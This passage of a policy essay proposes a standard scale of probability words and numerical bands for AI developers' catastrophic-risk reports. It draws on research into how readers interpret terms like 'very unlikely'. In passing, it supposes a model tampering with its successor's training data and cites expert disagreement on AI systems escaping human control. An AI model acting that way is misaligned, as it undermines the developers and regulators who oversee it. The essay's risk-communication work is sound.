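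AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, reports a related argument from a meeting on risk tiers, which are agreed levels of risk (AIGI, 2025). Society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, but most discussion of risk management is about one company at a time. Standard practices would probably make the combined risk easier to oversee, and numerical tiers could give people a common framework for comparing risks with benefits. This argument supports shared levels of risk rather than particular probability words, but the levels would need some shared vocabulary.

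No standards body or outside evaluator seems to have adopted a scale for AI risk reports. Like Anthropic, METR, which has reviewed more of Anthropic's reports than most outside reviewers, uses "low" and "plausible" without giving probability ranges for them.

### The event, the period and the conditions

A standard report would specify these before giving any probability. Otherwise nobody could check the estimate against events, which was the problem with about a fifth of the Canadian intelligence forecasts.

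A catastrophe, as California law defines it, would be a good event for every developer to estimate. Readers could then compare at least one estimate across all developers. A developer that worries mainly about larger harms could add a second estimate using its own definition.

One year would be a sensible period. The European Code already calls for developers to look 12 months ahead when they review their safety frameworks, and yearly figures are fairly easy to compare. But a model could tamper with its successor's training data this year and contribute to a catastrophe three years later. The report would therefore have to specify whether the model's action, the catastrophe or both must fall within the year.

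Readers also need two probability estimates. The first should cover the real situation, including the chance that safeguards fail. The second should assume that the most important safeguard has failed, so that readers know how much depends on it. The Code already requires developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a model whose full abilities have been drawn out in testing.

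Each probability word should appear with its numerical range beside it, as in "very unlikely (1 to 10%)", because a separate table has helped readers very little in experiments. Repeating the range throughout a long report would become tiresome, but it matters most in summaries and conclusions, which people are most likely to quote.

### Where does one word end and the next begin?

Most organisations let a committee choose the probability bands. Ho and colleagues based theirs on how readers already use the words, and compared two methods for doing this.

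The simpler method uses only each reader's best estimate of the probability a term means. The researchers plot how often readers give each number for "very unlikely" and for "unlikely", and put the boundary between the two terms where the curves cross.

The second method uses membership functions, which score how well a word fits each probability. In their study of climate wording, Ho and colleagues asked each reader for the lowest, best and highest probability that a word could mean, drew a triangular function from the three answers, and averaged the functions over all readers. The edge between two neighboring words is the probability at which the average score for one drops below the average score for the next.

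Here is an invented example with three readers. Each pair of scores gives "very unlikely" first and "unlikely" second.

| Reader | "Very unlikely": lowest, best, highest | "Unlikely": lowest, best, highest | Scores at 10% | Scores at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 15% | 5, 15, 35% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 |
| Ben | 0, 10, 20% | 10, 20, 40% | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Chloe | 0, 5, 25% | 10, 30, 50% | 0.75, 0 | 0.50, 0.25 |
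| **Average** | | | **0.75, 0.17** | **0.33, 0.58** |

For Ana, 10% is halfway between her best example of "very unlikely" (5%) and her upper limit (15%), so it scores 0.5. On average, "very unlikely" fits better at 10% and "unlikely" fits better at 15%. Between those two points, the average scores at p% are (95 − 5p) / 60 for "very unlikely" and (5p − 40) / 60 for "unlikely". They are equal at 13.5%, which is the edge between the two terms. This edge is a compromise, since Ana alone would switch words at 10%, Ben at 15% and Chloe at 17.5%.

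When Ho and colleagues applied the second method to the answers of about 340 Americans, it gave these bands:

| Term | Band from readers | IPCC's band |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–15% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 15–40% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 40–75% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 75–100% | 90–100% |

These bands matched British and Australian readers' estimates much better than the IPCC's bands did, even though those readers could see the IPCC's table when they answered.

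The choice of method made a bigger difference with the British intelligence analysts. The simpler method's bands matched only 58% of their readings, while the second method's bands matched 79%. When the researchers cut the list from eight terms to five, both methods reached almost 80%. A short list therefore seems safer, whichever method a standards body uses.

The range each word covers also depends on which other words are on the list. The American readers' scale had no term for an even chance, so "likely" began at 40%, and a writer could use it for an event with less than a 50% chance of happening. The analysts' list included "even chance", and "probably" began at 50%.

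### How low should the bands go?

Ho and colleagues' method needs some changes before it can set bands for rare catastrophes. In the climate study, they calculated average scores only at multiples of 5%, and the analysts rated multiples of 10%. Researchers could instead ask about odds such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. But if most readers have no settled word for 1 in 10,000, there may be no natural boundary between bands, and a committee would have to choose one.

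The lower half of a scale for AI might look like this:

| Term | Band | IPCC's band for the same term |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0.1–1% (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0–1% |

This scale follows Egg Syntax's suggestion of starting from the IPCC's terms, but removes the overlaps. Each band lies inside the IPCC's band for the same word, so the scale wouldn't mislead someone who knew the IPCC's. The boundary at 10% is also where the five-term scale for analysts switched from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". The bands would still conflict with those used by American intelligence agencies, where "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, which is another reason to print the numbers.

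The lowest term covers every probability below 1 in 1,000, so writers who used it would always need to add their own upper limit, as in "exceptionally unlikely (below 1 in 100,000)". If the staff's estimates covered more than one band, the report would give the whole range and all the terms that apply.

### How good is the evidence?

A separate sentence should rate the evidence, preferably without the word "confidence", since readers can mistake "low confidence" for "improbable". The report should state the criteria for each rating so that readers know what it means.

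For tests of AI models, Samwald and colleagues give more concrete criteria than the IPCC does, such as whether the sample is large enough, whether other researchers can reproduce the results, and whether the results would hold outside the test environment.

A rating could use three conditions: outsiders have reproduced the main results, the tests resemble real use, and the conclusion doesn't depend on one untested assumption. The evidence would be "strong" if all three were true, "moderate" if two were, and "limited" otherwise. These cut-offs are invented, and a standards body might choose better ones, but a critic could at least check each condition. For example, METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment would count against the third condition.

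The likelihood should already account for any doubts about the evidence. The rating would show how easily the estimate could change, and the report could include a short note that readers should not adjust the estimate for those doubts again.

### "Cannot rule out" and changes between reports

A standard scale could define "cannot rule out" to mean that the tests don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so the developer is applying the safeguards that the threshold requires. The developer would always follow the phrase with an estimate or with "we have no estimate".

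Regulators also need a definition of "ruled out". Samwald and colleagues expect developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless simpler ones can show that a risk is "conclusively ruled out". No number of tests can strictly do that. A workable standard might require strong evidence that the risk's probability is below an agreed limit.

The terms and bands should stay the same from one report to the next, and different organisations can share them. A Canadian climate assessment used the same confidence levels and likelihood statements as the IPCC (changingclimate.ca, *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*), so people who had learned the terms from one could read both.

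When a rating changes, the developer should state whether the likelihood, the evidence or the definition of the event has changed. The European Code already requires developers to log how and why they update their report on a model. A one-line entry such as "likelihood unchanged; evidence reduced from moderate to limited" would have prevented much of the confusion when Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

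### A real sentence in the new form

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote, "We currently believe that risks are low for each of our priority threat models". That one sentence covers four threats. For new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic also rated separately as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", the new form would look like this:

> Between [date] and [date], it is [term] ([lower limit] to [upper limit]) that a moderately resourced group will, with help from our models, create or obtain a new chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 ([number] deaths or more). This estimate assumes [safeguards and other conditions]. If [most important assumption] is wrong, the chance is [lower limit] to [upper limit]. The evidence is [strong, moderate or limited] because [reason].

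Anthropic's report gives the type of group, the type of weapon and the comparison with COVID-19. The probability term and the numbers have to stay blank, because "low risk" combines likelihood with severity and doesn't match any term on the scale. "Substantial uncertainty" suggests that the evidence is limited, but Anthropic didn't use these criteria, so the entry for evidence is blank too.

Anthropic's August estimates for such weapons would help fill in the first range. But they describe a single group, so Anthropic would also need to estimate how many groups might try and how much difference its models make.

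### Would the numbers be falsely precise?

Ho and colleagues mention this worry as one reason people avoid exact figures. But a band is a much weaker claim than an exact figure, and when a report leaves out the numbers, each reader chooses their own.

The objection is stronger for very small probabilities. The forecasting tournaments showed that people can make useful distinctions finer than the official bands, but the questions were about elections and economies, where forecasters could learn from their results. Nobody has shown that experts can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a 1 in 10,000 chance. This is a good reason to give only an upper limit.

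### Could a developer get into legal trouble?

California's law forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can enforce it with a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A company's lawyers might well prefer "very low" to "1 to 10%", because "very low" is hard to prove false. Similarly, Ho and colleagues point out that courts explain "reasonable doubt" with other vague phrases, such as "firmly convinced", partly because a figure like 90% could expose errors of judgement.

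The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest estimate of 1 to 10% should usually qualify, and a catastrophe wouldn't by itself make the estimate false, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. The developer's legal risk would be much greater if it published 1 to 10% while most of its staff privately thought the chance was 30%, but calling the chance "very low" could also be misleading in that case.

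If only one company published probability bands, it would take on a risk that its competitors avoided, because even an honest company might have to pay for a long legal dispute. This is a reason to require every developer to use the same scale, so that none is at a disadvantage for being clear.

### Would developers choose convenient labels?

If "unlikely" triggered expensive safeguards and "very unlikely" didn't, a company with an estimate of 11% would be tempted to find a reason to lower it to 9%. The temptation exists with vague words too, but a published scale shows the company where the cutoff is.

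Regulators could reduce the temptation by not tying safeguards to the probability words. Under the European Code, developers must define most of their risk tiers by what a model can do, and the tiers must be measurable. Companies could also show their staff's private estimates to an outside reviewer.

Fixed bands would also make manipulation easier to detect. If developers published 40 estimates, with 15 between 8 and 10% and only one between 10 and 12%, a regulator would have good reason to ask whether some had been lowered to stay under 10%. The regulator couldn't check for this if developers had described all 40 risks only as "low".

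### What if the evidence is too thin?

For some dangers, experts may not agree on even a rough range. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report says that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. A scale that forced every author to choose one probability band would produce guesses that looked like findings.

AI developers should therefore be allowed, like IPCC authors, to describe the evidence without giving a likelihood. They would have to write "no estimate" where the band would go and explain why. Otherwise, a developer could use this option to avoid giving unwelcome answers.

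This option may conflict with the European Code, which requires developers to estimate the probability of each large-scale risk. A very wide range would probably satisfy both. A regulator who reads "Our staff's estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5" learns that the question is open and that some staff are seriously worried.

### What if readers ignore the scale?

Many readers will interpret the scale's terms by their own habits, as they did in experiments that printed the numbers beside the IPCC's terms. Bands that matched those habits would help, but a standards body can't match them and also have separate bands for probabilities below 1%.

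Journalists and language models can also drop the bracketed numbers when they summarise a report. Writers could make this harder by putting the number in the main part of the sentence, as in "We put the chance at 1 to 10% (very unlikely)", which loses its main point without the figure. Readers who ignored the scale would be no worse off than they are now, unless the official-looking words made them more confident that they had understood.

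### An experiment with regulators, journalists and engineers

Most of the evidence for this design comes from students, the public and intelligence analysts reading about other subjects. A direct test would use people who read AI risk reports for their work.

Researchers could write a four-page risk report about an invented model from an invented company, so that nobody's opinion of a real developer affected the results. Before writing it, they would fix what the company believes, for example a chance of catastrophe of 1 to 10% within a year, based on limited evidence. Participants in each profession would receive one of four versions at random:

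| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Very low but not negligible", as in present reports |
| 2 | "Very unlikely", with the scale in an appendix |
| 3 | "Very unlikely (1 to 10%)" |
| 4 | The full design, with the event, period, conditions and evidence rating |

Everyone would then estimate the probability that the company had in mind. They would mark it on a line from 1 in 2 to 1 in a million, because whole percentages would hide differences below 1%. They would also judge whether particular accidents, such as one that killed 60 people, counted as a catastrophe, and how much the estimate might change with new evidence. Finally, they would give their own estimate of the danger. Researchers could use these answers to check whether worried readers interpret the same words as a higher probability, as the base rate studies suggest.

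Each profession would also do a task from its normal work. Regulators would decide whether to demand more tests, engineers would decide whether to install the model in a hospital, and journalists would write a headline and a short summary. A separate group of ordinary readers would estimate the probability from the journalists' text alone. If the journalists understood version 4 but their readers' estimates were no more accurate than with version 1, the design would have failed to inform the public.

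A week later, participants would read an updated report and try to identify whether the company had changed the likelihood, the evidence or the definition of a catastrophe. People who guessed would be right about a third of the time, and readers of version 1 might not do much better.

The researchers would mainly measure how widely probability estimates vary within each profession, dividing the highest estimate in the middle 80% by the lowest, as was done for Kucharski's quiz. They could announce in advance that a version would succeed only if its ratio was at most half that of version 1.

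The researchers would also compare how many estimates fell inside the intended band with each version. Wintle and colleagues found that roughly 60% did with words alone and 80% with numbers added in brackets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the researchers would need about 80 people per version. For a difference between 60% and 70%, they would need about 350 per version.

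Testing four versions on three professions, with 80 people from each profession per version, would take 960 participants, including 320 regulators. Few countries are likely to have that many officials who work on advanced AI, so the researchers would have to recruit internationally. They could instead test only versions 1 and 4, with 160 people from each profession, but then they would not learn whether the printed band alone works as well.
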